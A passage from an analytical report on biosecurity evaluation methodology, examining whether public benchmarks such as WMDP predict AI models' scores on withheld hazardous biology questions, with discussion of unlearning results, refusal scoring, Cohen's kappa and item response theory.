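However, the 122 private questions were originally part of the same project, so the hazardous text may have included some of the papers they were based on. If so, the unlearning acted directly on the sensitive knowledge, and the private score would have fallen even if the public and private questions had nothing in common except their source material. A stronger test would leave those papers out of the hazardous text and check whether the private score still fell.

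### What fell and what stayed

The table shows three models' percentage accuracy before and after RMU. Li and colleagues made the models unlearn biology and cybersecurity, but not chemistry, because they were less sure that the safety benefit there would outweigh the loss of general ability.

| Test | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology (public) | 63.7 → 31.2 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 74.8 → 34.0 |
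| WMDP chemistry (public) | 45.8 → 45.8 | 58.6 → 55.4 | 55.2 → 54.7 |
| MMLU virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
| MMLU college biology | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

A loss of general capability cannot explain the drop in biosecurity scores. Across the paper's four unmodified models (Zephyr-7B, Yi-34B, Mixtral and GPT-4), each extra point on MMLU goes with about 0.7 extra points on WMDP biology. Zephyr-7B lost one point on MMLU, so on that pattern it should have lost less than one point on WMDP biology, but it lost 32.5. Yi-34B lost 44.6 points on WMDP biology and 2.0 on MMLU, and Mixtral lost 40.8 and 1.1.

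Suppose Zephyr-7B's private score fell by about 32 points, as its public score did. The margin on that fall would be about ±12 points, because each of the two private scores has its own sampling error. Even at the low end, the model would have lost about 20 points on the withheld questions while its general knowledge barely changed. This is the strongest result in the private test, and it shows that something other than general capability links the two sets, even if their levels aren't exactly the same.

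After RMU, Zephyr-7B's and Yi-34B's scores on MMLU's virology questions, which cover introductory and harmless material, dropped to the level of guessing. College biology scores fell by only a few points, and chemistry scores hardly changed, even though the chemistry questions include some about hazardous substances. RMU therefore seems to have removed knowledge by subject rather than by how dangerous it was, taking out both harmless and sensitive virology and leaving chemistry in place.

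The joint fall is good evidence that WMDP's public and private biology questions share a domain skill, but it is not evidence that they share a hazard-specific skill. A model that has lost basic knowledge of viruses will fail both public and sensitive questions about them. That doesn't show that every model that passes the public questions can also answer the sensitive ones.

The drop in virology partly results from how Li and colleagues set up the training. They used Wikipedia as the ordinary text because RMU worked better when the two kinds of text were clearly different, but they acknowledge that, as a result, the method cannot precisely separate what to remove from what to keep. They also collected and released a set of general biology papers that could have been used instead. An experiment that used those papers to protect harmless virology would be more informative. If the private score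 fell while the harmless virology score held steady, the shared skill would have to be narrower than virology.

It's also unclear whether the altered models lack the knowledge or just can't use it. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers on half of the public questions to predict the right answers from the models' hidden states, then tested them on the other half. The classifiers did only slightly better than chance, which suggests that the knowledge was gone or very hard to extract. But when the team applied unlearning to Mistral-7B, the model from which Zephyr-7B was made, and then trained it further on the cybersecurity text, its WMDP cybersecurity score recovered. They suggest that RMU, which changes only three layers, may obscure knowledge more than it removes it.

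If the method mainly disrupts a model whenever it reads about viruses, the joint fall shows even less about knowledge. The public and private scores would fall together because both sets mention viruses. Researchers could test this by extending the recovery experiment, retraining an unlearned model on yellow-level material alone to see whether the private score recovers along with the public one. If only the public score recovered, the two sets would depend on different knowledge.

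### Unlearning methods that failed

Li and colleagues also tried three older unlearning methods on Zephyr-7B, and the failures could have been more useful for this question than the successes. LLMU cut the MMLU score from 58.1% to 44.7% but lowered the WMDP biology score by only 4.2 points, to 59.5%. SCRUB and SSD lowered both scores. RMU, in contrast to LLMU, lowered the biology score much more than the MMLU score.

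| Version of Zephyr-7B | WMDP biology (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.7 | 58.1 |
| After LLMU | 59.5 | 44.7 |
| After SCRUB | 43.8 | 51.2 |
| After SSD | 50.2 | 40.7 |
| After RMU | 31.2 | 57.1 |

WMDP biology and MMLU have a Pearson correlation of 0.97 across the four unmodified models, but −0.21 across these five versions of one model. General ability and biosecurity knowledge normally rise together, but here they do not, which makes it easier to see which of them the private score tracks.

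The version damaged by LLMU would be an especially good test. If its private score stayed near 60%, the private questions would depend mostly on knowledge of the subject, as the public ones seem to. If it fell to 45%, they would depend more on general ability, perhaps because they require more reasoning. In that case, WMDP would be misleading for any model whose biological knowledge was stronger or weaker than its general ability would suggest. Testing all five versions would not replace a panel of independent models, because they come from one model and the methods damage it in ways that ordinary training doesn't. It would take little work, though, since the private set and all five versions already exist.

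### Harmless benchmarks with a private part

Many benchmarks keep some questions private only to prevent contamination. Comparing their public and private questions shows how closely two sets can be expected to agree when nobody has sorted them by danger. Because the questions are harmless, the comparison provides no evidence about hazardous knowledge.

Zhang, Konomi and colleagues (2026) collected 21,805 multiple-choice questions in Greek for *GreekMMLU* from school, university, professional and government exams. They kept about 23% of the questions in each of 45 subjects private, so the 4,948 private questions and the 16,857 public ones cover almost the same mix of material.

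Models' scores on two sets like these should correlate almost perfectly. A model that gets 60% right has a sampling error of 0.7 percentage points on the private part and 0.4 on the public part, while the more than 80 models tested scored from near chance to 93%. If their true scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, the expected correlation between the two parts would be above 0.99. A high correlation on such a benchmark therefore mainly reflects the large number of questions and the wide differences between models.

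*GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) had a much smaller private set, with 205 problems against 615 public ones. Its problems combine several kinds of reasoning with widely available knowledge. In one, a historian presents a letter dated 1955 and asks which building hosted the meeting it describes. The letterhead includes a ZIP code, but the United States didn't introduce ZIP codes until 1963, so the meeting probably never took place.

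Researchers at Meta kept all 820 problems private until they had tested the models on their leaderboard, so none of those models could have trained on the problems. The gap between public and private scores at that point gives a baseline free of memorisation. If later models do relatively better on the public problems, training on those problems is a likely reason. WMDP has no comparable series of scores. Its public and private scores matched at about 64%, but the private test used a 2023 model, from before the benchmark was public, and the match may not hold for models trained after the questions appeared online.

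GIM's private part is small but should agree closely with the public part. Patel and colleagues measure ability in logits, where one unit raises the expected score on a typical problem from 50% to about 73%. The models on their leaderboard span roughly three logits, with 95% margins of about ±0.05 for most models. Using only a quarter of the problems would double the margin to ±0.10. The true margin is probably wider, because the calculation treats five AI judges' marks on the same answers as separate evidence, even though the judges agree closely. Allowing for this could double the margin again. Even then, if the models' abilities have a standard deviation of 0.7 logits, the expected correlation between the two parts is about 0.98.

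Such a figure rests on fewer models than it appears to. GIM's leaderboard has 47 entries but only 22 models, many of which appear several times with different amounts of thinking time. Several settings of one model provide less evidence than the same number of separate models, as do several models from one developer.

Researchers can also write a new private set to match a public one. Scale AI did this in 2024 with GSM1k, a set of school arithmetic problems modelled on GSM8K, a public set from 2021. The strongest models lost little, but several families of models scored lower on the new problems, which suggested that they had partly memorised the old ones. Reporting only the correlation between the two sets of scores could have hidden this drop.

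GreekMMLU's private questions give less protection against this problem than they might appear to. The questions come from publicly available exams. Zhang and colleagues reasonably expect limited memorisation because many of these exams are in PDF files that the usual collections of web text leave out. But a model that did train on the exams could have seen both the public and private questions. Its scores on both would then be too high, but they would still agree.

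### Splitting questions by hazard

GreekMMLU and GIM were both designed so that the private questions would resemble the public ones. The owners of a surrogate benchmark, by contrast, withhold questions because those questions differ from the ones they release. The agreement between public and private questions in GreekMMLU and GIM therefore shows the most agreement a surrogate could normally achieve with the same number of questions and the same models, rather than how much it actually achieves.

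A simple model makes the difference clear. Suppose public scores depend only on an ability A, which combines general capability and domain skill. Scores on the withheld questions depend on A and also on a hazard-specific skill H, and A and H are unrelated. Ignoring noise, the correlation between the public and withheld scores is

r = SD(A) / √(SD(A)² + SD(H)²)

where SD is the standard deviation across models. If A has a standard deviation of 12 points and H has one of 9 points, the correlation is 12/15 = 0.80. If H has a standard deviation of only 4 points, the correlation is 0.95.

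Suppose someone mixes all the questions and splits them at random. Each half contains the same share of hazardous questions, so a model that is unusually good at them gains equally on both. Without noise, the two halves correlate at 1 however much H varies, so comparing them can't reveal the skill that a surrogate is most likely to miss.

The WMDP test can't measure H either. Estimating how much hazard-specific skill varies requires models that differ in that skill, but the original and unlearned versions of Zephyr-7B differ mainly in their knowledge of a whole field.

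GreekMMLU illustrates, in a harmless domain, how a non-random split between public and withheld questions could mislead. Zhang and colleagues found that models specially trained on Greek did better, particularly on subjects that need knowledge of Greek culture, where general multilingual models were weak. If the researchers had published the questions on subjects such as physics and economics and withheld those on Greek history, literature and traditions, the specially trained models would probably have done better on the withheld part than their public scores predicted. A developer that trained a model on specialist virology papers could create the same kind of error in a biosecurity surrogate.

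Not every uneven split has such a large effect. When Patel and colleagues scored models separately on each category of problem, most results were within a few tenths of a logit of the overall score, and the ranking usually stayed the same. They think this is because a typical GIM problem needs several kinds of reasoning at once, so every category measures much the same ability. A public surrogate might therefore predict performance on sensitive biology questions well if they are hard mainly because of the reasoning they require, but there is less reason to expect this if they are hard because they require rare facts.

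In GIM, the differences between leading models shrank sharply on problems labelled as biology or chemistry. Range restriction could therefore be especially severe for surrogate benchmarks in these subjects.

The fairest comparison would compare a public-private split with a random split on the same models. A developer with a private test could score a panel of models on it and on a public surrogate, and correlate the two sets of scores. The developer could then draw two random sets of public questions, one as long as the private test, and correlate the models' scores on those. Suppose the first correlation were 0.80 and the second 0.97. Most of the difference would have to come from how the private questions differ from the public ones, rather than from noise in the choice of questions.

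That difference might not be hazard, since sensitive questions may also be harder, longer or more technical. Ideally, the developer would pick public questions that match them in those respects before drawing the random sets. The developer could do all this without publishing any private questions. It could release the two correlations or, better still, each model's pair of scores, which would also show outsiders whether the private scores were high or low.

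## Do models keep their order as the biology tested gets more dangerous?

SecureBio has written three tests of practical biology that share a format but cover increasingly dangerous subjects. Several developers have published their models' scores on all three. If models kept the same order from ordinary laboratory methods to dangerous pathogens, that would be indirect evidence that harmless questions can stand in for hazardous ones. In the published scores, weak models mostly score below strong ones on every test, but the order of the strongest models often changes between tests. The order also depends on how testers treat refusals.

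### Three private tests

The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers methods that any molecular biology laboratory needs. The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical virology that could serve both legitimate research and misuse. SecureBio excluded general molecular biology and overtly hazardous material from this test. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers laboratory work with pathogens that an expert panel considered especially worrying, including some influenza viruses, coronaviruses and poxviruses. On WMDP's colour scale, the three subjects run roughly from green through yellow towards red.

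Anyone can download WMDP, but none of these three tests is public. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) describes the molecular biology and pathogen tests as non-public and says SecureBio licenses its evaluations to several leading developers. SecureBio has published a paper about the virology test, but Meta lists that test's questions as private.

| Test | Subject | Access | Experts' score (%) |
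|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Ordinary laboratory methods | Private, shared with developers | 32.5 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Dual-use virology, nothing overtly hazardous | Paper public, questions private | 22.2 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Pathogens of high concern | Private, shared with developers | 31.0 |

SecureBio keeps all three tests from the public and did not release the milder two to stand in for the pathogen test, so no two of them are strictly a surrogate and its target. Comparing them can show whether models keep their order when the subject changes within biology, but not whether WMDP predicts a company's secret weapons test.

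The experts' scores come from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). Experts found the pathogen questions about as hard as the ordinary ones, so a more dangerous subject doesn't necessarily make a harder test. In the same study, novices working with AI models scored below the experts on molecular biology (25.3%) but well above them on pathogens (41.3%). Someone who saw only the molecular biology results would have wrongly expected the experts to stay ahead on the more dangerous subject.

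### Meta's comparisons

Meta has published three sets of scores, and for each set it ran the same models on all three tests. It published no correlations between the tests, so the coefficients below are this report's own calculations from Meta's scores.

Four open models kept the same order on all three tests in Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026). OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b came first, followed by Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-Coder and Code World Model. If the tests had nothing in common, all three orders would match only once in 576 times. The tests clearly share something, but the pathogen scores, which ran from 31% to 48%, have 95% margins of about ±8 points, and the only two ranges that don't overlap are those of the first and last models.

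Stronger models keep their order less consistently. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) covers six models, including Muse Spark and Contemplating, a version of it that uses more computation for reasoning. Meta removed refusals before scoring.

| Model | Molecular biology (%) | Virology (%) | Pathogens (%) | Pathogens minus molecular biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
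| Muse Spark | 54.4 | 49.7 | 55.7 | +1.3 |
| Muse Spark Contemplating | 52.0 | 51.9 | 60.9 | +8.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.9 | 49.5 | 63.0 | +11.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.0 | 46.9 | 64.3 | +16.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 45.1 | 41.6 | 53.8 | +8.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 41.2 | 26.1 | 44.9 | +3.7 |

Between molecular biology and virology, only the two versions of Muse Spark swap places, so Spearman's ρ is 0.94. Between molecular biology and pathogens, the top four models reverse their order completely, but ρ is still 0.43 because Kimi K2.5 and Llama 4 Maverick stay fifth and sixth. Removing Llama would lower ρ to 0, and removing Kimi as well would lower it to −1. This is an extreme case of range restriction, since nearly all the agreement comes from including two weaker models.

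Pearson's r between molecular biology and pathogen scores is higher, at 0.68, but Llama alone accounts for three quarters of the numerator.

Six models are too few to establish that the order really changes. The 95% interval for a ρ of 0.43 runs from −0.62 to 0.93, and two of the top four entries are versions of one model. On molecular biology, Muse Spark Contemplating and GPT-5.4 are only 0.1 points apart, so one question could have reversed their order.

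The gap between the two scores, shown in the last column of the table, is more informative than the ranks. If one conversion rule worked for every model, models with similar molecular biology scores would have similar gaps. But Muse Spark scores 1.3 points higher on the pathogen test than on the molecular biology test, while Gemini scores 16.3 points higher. If the pathogen test had about 100 questions, as its July 2026 release does, the choice of questions would give the difference between two such gaps a standard error of up to about 8.5 points. The observed difference of 15 points is a little under two standard errors and comes from picking the two most extreme models, so it is suggestive but could still be due to chance.

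One possible cause is filtered training data. Mueller and Donoughe report that SecureBio gave developers lists of dangerous biological topics to filter out of training data, and that these lists influenced the design of several unnamed leading models. A model trained on filtered data might keep its skill in ordinary methods but do worse on pathogens.

A month later, Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) gave scores for four models, with a similar pattern.

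| Model | Molecular biology (%) | Virology (%) | Pathogens (%) | WMDP biology (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.0 | 52.1 | 67.7 | 90.4 |
| Muse Spark 1.0 | 54.4 | 49.7 | 55.7 | 88.4 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 53.2 | 52.0 | 61.9 | 89.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.2 | 44.6 | 62.9 | 89.5 |

GPT-5.5 came first on every test. Gemini came last by a wide margin on the two milder tests but second on pathogens. Gemini and the original Muse Spark are in both tables, so this confirmation isn't fully independent.

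WMDP's biology questions are the only public surrogate in these reports. In the July table, the four models rank in the same order on those questions as on the pathogen test. The next table compares all three of Meta's panels.

| Spearman's ρ (original calculations) | May 2026, 4 models | June 2026, 6 models | July 2026, 4 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology and virology | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
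| Virology and pathogens | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Molecular biology and pathogens | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| WMDP biology and pathogens | 0.80 | 0.40 (4 models) | 1.00 |

In the two later panels, the milder tests agree with each other better than either agrees with the pathogen test, as expected if the dangerous subject requires something extra. WMDP has no consistent advantage or disadvantage. Its perfect match in July would happen by chance one time in 24. The four WMDP scores lie within 2 points of each other, each with a sampling error of more than 0.8 points, while the same models' scores on the pathogen test span more than 12 points. Even if the order is real, an outsider who saw WMDP scores of 88.4% and 90.4% would have no reason to expect so large a difference on the private test.

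### How stable are the scores?

A change in rank may mean little when scores are close, because the same model's score can vary between tests. SecureBio's and Meta's scores for GPT-5.5 differ by at most 0.2 points on molecular biology and virology, but by 3 points on pathogens (64.7% and 67.7%). SecureBio tested a pre-release version, which may explain part of the difference. Meta reports two scores for Llama 4 Maverick on the pathogen test, 39.4% and 44.9%. Several of the rank changes in Meta's tables depend on gaps smaller than this 5.5-point difference.

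Testers can also disagree about how models rank. In SecureBio's testing, Gemini 3.1 Pro outperformed every human expert on the virology test and GPT-5.4 did not. In Meta's testing, GPT-5.4 scored 2.6 points higher than Gemini. The measures differ, because SecureBio compares a model with each expert only on the questions that the expert answered. Still, the example shows how easily the order of two strong models can change.

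A larger set of models, all run by one tester, would help. SecureBio's public dashboard covers more than three years of models from nine companies, all run with identical configurations. Anyone could use its scores to repeat the calculations above on more models. The dashboard also combines results into a Bio Capabilities Index, but one number per model isn't enough to tell whether the order changes between ordinary and dangerous biology.

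### Five models within one point

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares 13 open models, more than any of Meta's reports. Reflection's own model, Beam, ranked higher as the subject got more dangerous. It came eighth on molecular biology (48.5%), the most ordinary subject, tied for third on the text-only part of the virology test (52%), and came first on pathogens (61%), the most dangerous subject.

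However, Beam's lead on the pathogen test is so small that another run could easily have produced a different winner. Reflection ran the 100 questions three times, for 300 attempts per model. Beam got 183 right (61%), GLM-5.2 got 182 (60.7%), and Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen 3.8 Max each got 180 (60%).

A different set of 100 questions could change the order even more, since a score near 60% has a sampling error of almost 5 points. All 13 models answered the same questions, which removes some of that error when comparing them, but the remaining error is probably still larger than one point. The top five are effectively tied, so their order on a milder test could not have reliably predicted their order on this one.

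The comparison between Beam and Kimi K3 is more robust. Kimi K3 led Beam by 10.8 points on molecular biology, which covers ordinary methods, but trailed by 1.6 points on virology and 1 point on pathogens, the two more sensitive subjects.

Reflection counts any refusal on these tests as a wrong answer and doesn't report refusals separately. In a different test, Beam refused more high-risk biology requests than all but one of the other models. If it also refused some of the pathogen questions, its score understates how many it can answer correctly.

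### How refusals change the order

A refusal gives no direct evidence of whether a model could have answered correctly, and how testers score refusals can change which model ranks first. They can count refusals as wrong, as Reflection does, or compute a refusal-corrected score, which is accuracy on only the questions the model answered.

SecureBio's April 2026 assessment of GPT-5.5 shows how much refusals can matter. OpenAI had switched off its biological content filter for the assessment, and the model refused only 0.1% of the pathogen test and scored 64.7%. Only GPT-5.4, which refused 35% of the test, and Claude Opus 4, which refused over 90%, had higher refusal-corrected scores. On molecular biology, only Opus 4 was ahead of GPT-5.5, and it refused more than half of that test.

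It is hard to believe that Opus 4, released in May 2025, knew more about dangerous pathogens than every model SecureBio tested in the following 11 months. A likelier explanation is that the few questions it answered were easier than the rest. Suppose a model refuses a share q of the questions, gets a share a of the others right, and would have got a share b of the refused ones right. Its accuracy on the whole test would have been

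true accuracy = (1 − q)a + qb

and the refusal-corrected score, a, is wrong by

a − true accuracy = q(a − b)

The error is zero if the refused questions are a random sample of the test, because a and b are then equal on average. But models tend to refuse questions that look dangerous. If those are also the more specialised ones, b is lower than a and the corrected score is too high. If b is 20 points below a, the corrected score is 7 points too high for a model that refuses 35% of the test and 18 points too high for one that refuses 90%. If the refused questions are easier, the corrected score is too low.

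For example, suppose GPT-5.4 scored 66% on the pathogen questions it answered, and so answered 43% of the full test correctly. Its true accuracy could be anywhere from 43%, if it knew none of the refused answers, to 78%, if it knew them all. It would fall behind GPT-5.5 if its accuracy on the refused questions was below about 62%, only four points lower than on the questions it answered.

Opus 4's score is so uncertain that it is almost meaningless. If it answered 10% of the test and got 70% of those questions right, its true accuracy on the whole test could be anywhere from 7% to 97%. On a 100-question test, the 70% would also be based on only about ten questions, with a margin of error of ±28 points.

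Refusals are a particular problem for comparing harmless and hazardous questions. If a model answers only the mildest part of the pathogen test, its corrected score measures something closer to ordinary virology. The correlation with a milder test could then rise because refusals have removed the dangerous questions that the comparison is meant to cover.

Counting refusals as wrong also requires an assumption, that b is zero and a model knows nothing about what it refuses. The two methods can rank models differently, as they do on SecureBio's World Class Bio test, a private set of 96 open-ended questions on rare expert knowledge. GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 had refusal-corrected scores of 63.2%, 57.2% and 56.2%, compared with 53.2% for GPT-5.5. But they each refused about 16% of the test, while GPT-5.5 refused 4.9%. If refusals count as wrong, their scores drop to roughly 53%, 48% and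 47%, and GPT-5.5 moves from fourth place to second or level with first.

Reflection's results on the same test show a smaller shift. Beam refused 4.9% of the questions, and it ranked eighth when refusals were counted as wrong but sixth when they were excluded.

A refusal can also contain an answer. When GPT-5.5 declined one of SecureBio's practical tasks, it typically still submitted something partly correct. A tester who drops every response that includes a refusal therefore throws away some evidence of what the model can do. (Whether refusing and knowing are separate traits is a further question.)

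Some developers avoid the problem by leaving out models that often refuse. Meta's July table has no biology scores for Claude Opus 4.8 for this reason. Omitting a score is better than publishing a misleading one, but it limits the published panels to models that mostly answered, so the correlations may not hold for models with the strictest safeguards.

The cleanest solution is to test a version of each model without safeguards. SecureBio came close to this with GPT-5.5, and Meta has a "helpful-only" version of Muse Spark 1.1 that never went through refusal training. Outsiders usually can't get such versions. A tester with only the public models could score them all on the questions that every model answered. Every model would then take the same test, although it would probably be milder than the original.

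### From questions to practical tasks

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on three practical tasks that require software tools. Liquid Handling Robot is a benign automation task. Fragment Design is routine in research but could also help with misuse. Screening Evasion is the most sensitive, and Liu and colleagues withheld its instructions for safety reasons but published those for the other two tasks. ABC-Bench therefore comes closer than SecureBio's question sets to a split between released and withheld items, although the released tasks were not designed as stand-ins for the withheld one.

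The scores below leave out refusals.

| Model | Liquid Handling Robot (%) | Fragment Design (%) | Share of Fragment Design refused (%) | Screening Evasion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 94 | 0 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 70 | 50 | Refused all |
| Claude Opus 4 | 93 | 71 | 52 | Refused 90 or more |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90 | 100 | 58 | Refused all |
| GPT-5.4 | 73 | 91 | 28 | Refused all |
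| Kimi K2.5 | 73 | 75 | 1 | 44 |
| Qwen3.5 | 57 | 76 | 0 | 57 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51 | 96 | 0 | 39 |

Only four models have a usable score on Screening Evasion, the withheld task. Across those four, Spearman's ρ with Screening Evasion (again calculated for this report) is 0.80 for the robot task and −0.20 for Fragment Design. Claude Sonnet 4 causes most of the difference, since it was the best of the four at Fragment Design and the worst at the other two tasks. Neither coefficient is reliable with only four models.

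The two released tasks also rank the models differently. Their ρ is −0.35 across all eight models, and −0.21 without the three that refused at least half of Fragment Design. So a low correlation between a released and a withheld task may have nothing to do with danger. The two released tasks may require different skills, and the robot scores are noisy, with standard errors of 11 to 14 points for the weaker models.

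Refusals again affect the ranking. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 58% of the Fragment Design attempts and had a perfect score on the rest. If refusals counted as wrong, it would fall from first place to sixth.

The four models that attempted all three tasks averaged 85% on Fragment Design, 70% on the robot task and 55% on Screening Evasion. Liu and colleagues attribute the lower Screening Evasion scores to the lack of a published protocol, which meant models had to solve a new problem. Human experts did not find Screening Evasion harder than the robot task; they averaged 33% on Fragment Design, 20% on the robot task and 22% on Screening Evasion. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* notes that the human scores partly reflect coding ability, because all three tasks involved programming.

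This is a problem for surrogates made of published knowledge. A model's public score may be a fair guide to its performance on the withheld questions if they also concern documented facts, but it is likely to overstate the model's ability if they require working out something that nobody has written down. ABC-Bench can't separate the effect of having no published protocol from the effect of danger, because its most sensitive task is also the only one without a published protocol. Separating them would require a harmless task that also has no published protocol.

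Reflection's results suggest that moving from questions to tasks can change the models' ranking more than moving to a more dangerous subject. Beam ranked first of 13 models on the pathogen questions but eleventh on both Fragment Design and Screening Evasion.

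## Can agreement be checked item by item?

The comparisons so far mostly used total scores, which can hide where two tests disagree. A model might score 60% on both a surrogate and a withheld test, but earn most of its marks on viruses in one and on bacteria in the other. Item-level agreement would expose the difference, but it is harder to compute because the questions on one test have no natural counterparts on the other, whereas every model has a total score on both.

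To check agreement item by item, a researcher must either match each withheld item with a comparable surrogate item or put all the items on one difficulty scale. No published study appears to have done either with withheld hazardous items. The results below come from public safety benchmarks, translated questions and other substitutes, and the worked examples use invented numbers.

### Writing a harmless twin

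In the matched-pair method, experts with access to the withheld items write a harmless twin for each one. A good twin requires the same kind of reasoning, format and level of detail, and differs only in how dangerous the answer is. For example, if a withheld question is about a fault in laboratory work with a dangerous pathogen, its twin might be about the same fault in work with a harmless strain.

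Other experts then need to confirm that the twins are harmless. *Membrane* (2026), a paper on protecting AI agents from harmful requests, includes 320 harmless counterparts to prompts from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. Three of its authors independently rated 100 of the counterparts. For 97 of them, no rater thought complying would cause real harm, and for each of the other three, only one did. These counterparts test whether a model refuses rather than what it knows, but twins for knowledge questions would need the same kind of check.

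The tester next gives a model both questions in every pair and counts how many pairs have each of four outcomes. Suppose a model answers 100 pairs and gets 90 questions right on each side.

| | Withheld item right | Withheld item wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate item right | 82 | 8 |
| Surrogate item wrong | 8 | 2 |

The two halves had the same result in 82 + 2 = 84 pairs, so the raw agreement is 84%. Nearly all of that agreement would occur even if the results on the two halves were unrelated. A model that gets 90% right on each side would get both halves right in about 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of random pairs and both wrong in about 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, which adds up to 82% agreement by chance.

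Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the pairs achieve:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.11, which is close to zero. If the questions were harder and the model got 50 right on each side, with both halves right in 42 pairs and both wrong in 42, raw agreement would still be 84%. But chance agreement would fall to 50%, and κ would rise to 0.68.

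Easy sets are common. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, examined four sets of harmful requests from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard. In three of them, models passed an average of 92% to 94% of the items. If a model passed 93% of the items in each of two such sets, and each item in one set were paired at random with an item in the other, its results would match in about 87% of the pairs.

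Kappa corrects for this but becomes unreliable when almost every result is the same. In the easy example it depends on a few wrong answers, and its 95% margin is about ±0.40, compared with ±0.14 in the harder example. In the *Membrane* ratings, an extreme case, the raters almost always agreed that the counterparts were harmless, yet the three-rater version of kappa for those counts is about zero because chance agreement is 98%. The paper reports 0.56, but it uses a lower threshold for calling a request harmful. Twins are therefore most informative when the model fails a sizable share of both halves.

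Combining results from different models can also inflate kappa. Suppose a strong model gets 90% right on both the public and private items, a weak one gets 30% right on both, and paired items agree no more often than chance for either model. Kappa is then zero for each model. If a tester puts their results in one table, raw agreement is 70%, chance agreement is 52%, and κ rises to 0.38, only because the strong model tends to get both items in a pair right and the weak one tends to get both wrong. The tester should calculate kappa for each model and then average the values.

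Even within one model, the two items in a pair may agree only because they share a subject. A model that is better at questions about bacteria than viruses will do better on both halves of every bacteria pair. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), a study of risk detectors that use a model's internal activity, addresses a similar problem by keeping every score fixed, shuffling the harmless partners within each category of request, and comparing the true pairs with the shuffled ones. If 84% of true pairs agreed, compared with 83% of pairs shuffled within the same subject, the careful matching would have added almost nothing to the agreement.

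Perfect agreement is also out of reach, because a model may answer the same question differently on another day. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, repeatedly asked the same online models the same questions. On one benchmark, the results changed for a median of 2.8% of items. On another, where the automatic grader was sensitive to small differences in an answer, they changed for 25%. Results on twin questions can't be expected to match more often than repeated results on the same question, so a tester should first measure how often those repeated results match.

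### Putting all the questions on one scale

Item response theory (IRT) removes the need for twins. From a table of right and wrong answers, it estimates each model's ability together with the properties of each item. In the two-parameter version, the probability that a model answers an item correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ (theta) is the model's ability. The item's difficulty, b, is the ability at which a model has an even chance of getting it right. Its discrimination, a, is how sharply the chance of success rises around that point. A model one unit above an item's difficulty has a 73% chance of success if a is 1 and an 88% chance if a is 2. If a is close to zero, strong and weak models do about equally well, and the item provides almost no information about ability. For multiple-choice tests, researchers often add a third parameter for guessing.

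An analyst could put the difficulties of surrogate and withheld items in the same units by giving both sets to the same panel of models. The analyst would first estimate each model's ability, θ, from its surrogate answers. Holding those abilities fixed, the analyst would then find the discrimination, a, and difficulty, b, that best fit the panel's answers to each withheld item.

A new model would then need to take only the surrogate test. Its θ gives a predicted chance of success on every withheld item. The average of those chances is its predicted withheld score, which a correlation coefficient alone can't provide. For example, if three withheld items have difficulties of −1, 0.5 and 2 and a discrimination of 1, a model with θ = 1 has chances of 88%, 62% and 27%, so its predicted score is 59%.

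In GIM, Patel and colleagues fitted harmless public and private problems together on one scale, then scored each leaderboard entry separately on the public and private ones. The two sets of scores correlated at about 0.97, close to the 0.98 expected if only the choice of problems made them differ. The median gap between an entry's two scores was about 0.13 units, enough to move a 50% chance of success to 53%. One entry in 20 had a gap of about 0.45 units or more, enough to move a 50% chance to 61%.

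GIM's two parts test the same things, so this shows the best the method can do. If the withheld items depend on a different ability, the calculation will still produce a difficulty for each of them. The only sign of the mismatch may be that abilities estimated from the surrogate predict the withheld answers badly.

IRT also needs many models. Even if an analyst knew each model's ability exactly, the difficulty of an item with a discrimination of 1 would have a standard error of at least 0.45 units with 20 models, compared with 0.14 with 192. Discrimination is even harder to estimate. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves and picked the 25 HarmBench items that discriminated best in one half. In the other half, those items kept only 38% of their apparent discrimination. Pulling extreme estimates towards typical values raised this to 76%. A developer with 20 models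 could probably estimate a withheld test's general difficulty, but not each item's discrimination.

### How alike are near-perfect twins?

Translated questions can test both methods without hazardous content, since a translation is about as close a match to the original question as anyone could write. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, gave 102 models the same 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages and estimated each problem's difficulty separately in each language. If translation had not affected relative difficulty, the problems would have kept nearly the same order of difficulty in every language. The average rank correlation between two languages was only 0.50, with 0.67 for English and Spanish and 0.19 for French and Telugu.

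Estimation noise does not seem to be the main cause of the differences between languages, because item estimates from two separate halves of the models were similar within a single language. Discrimination carried over between languages much worse than difficulty, with an average correlation of about 0.10, so an item that separates strong models from weak ones in one language may not do so in another.

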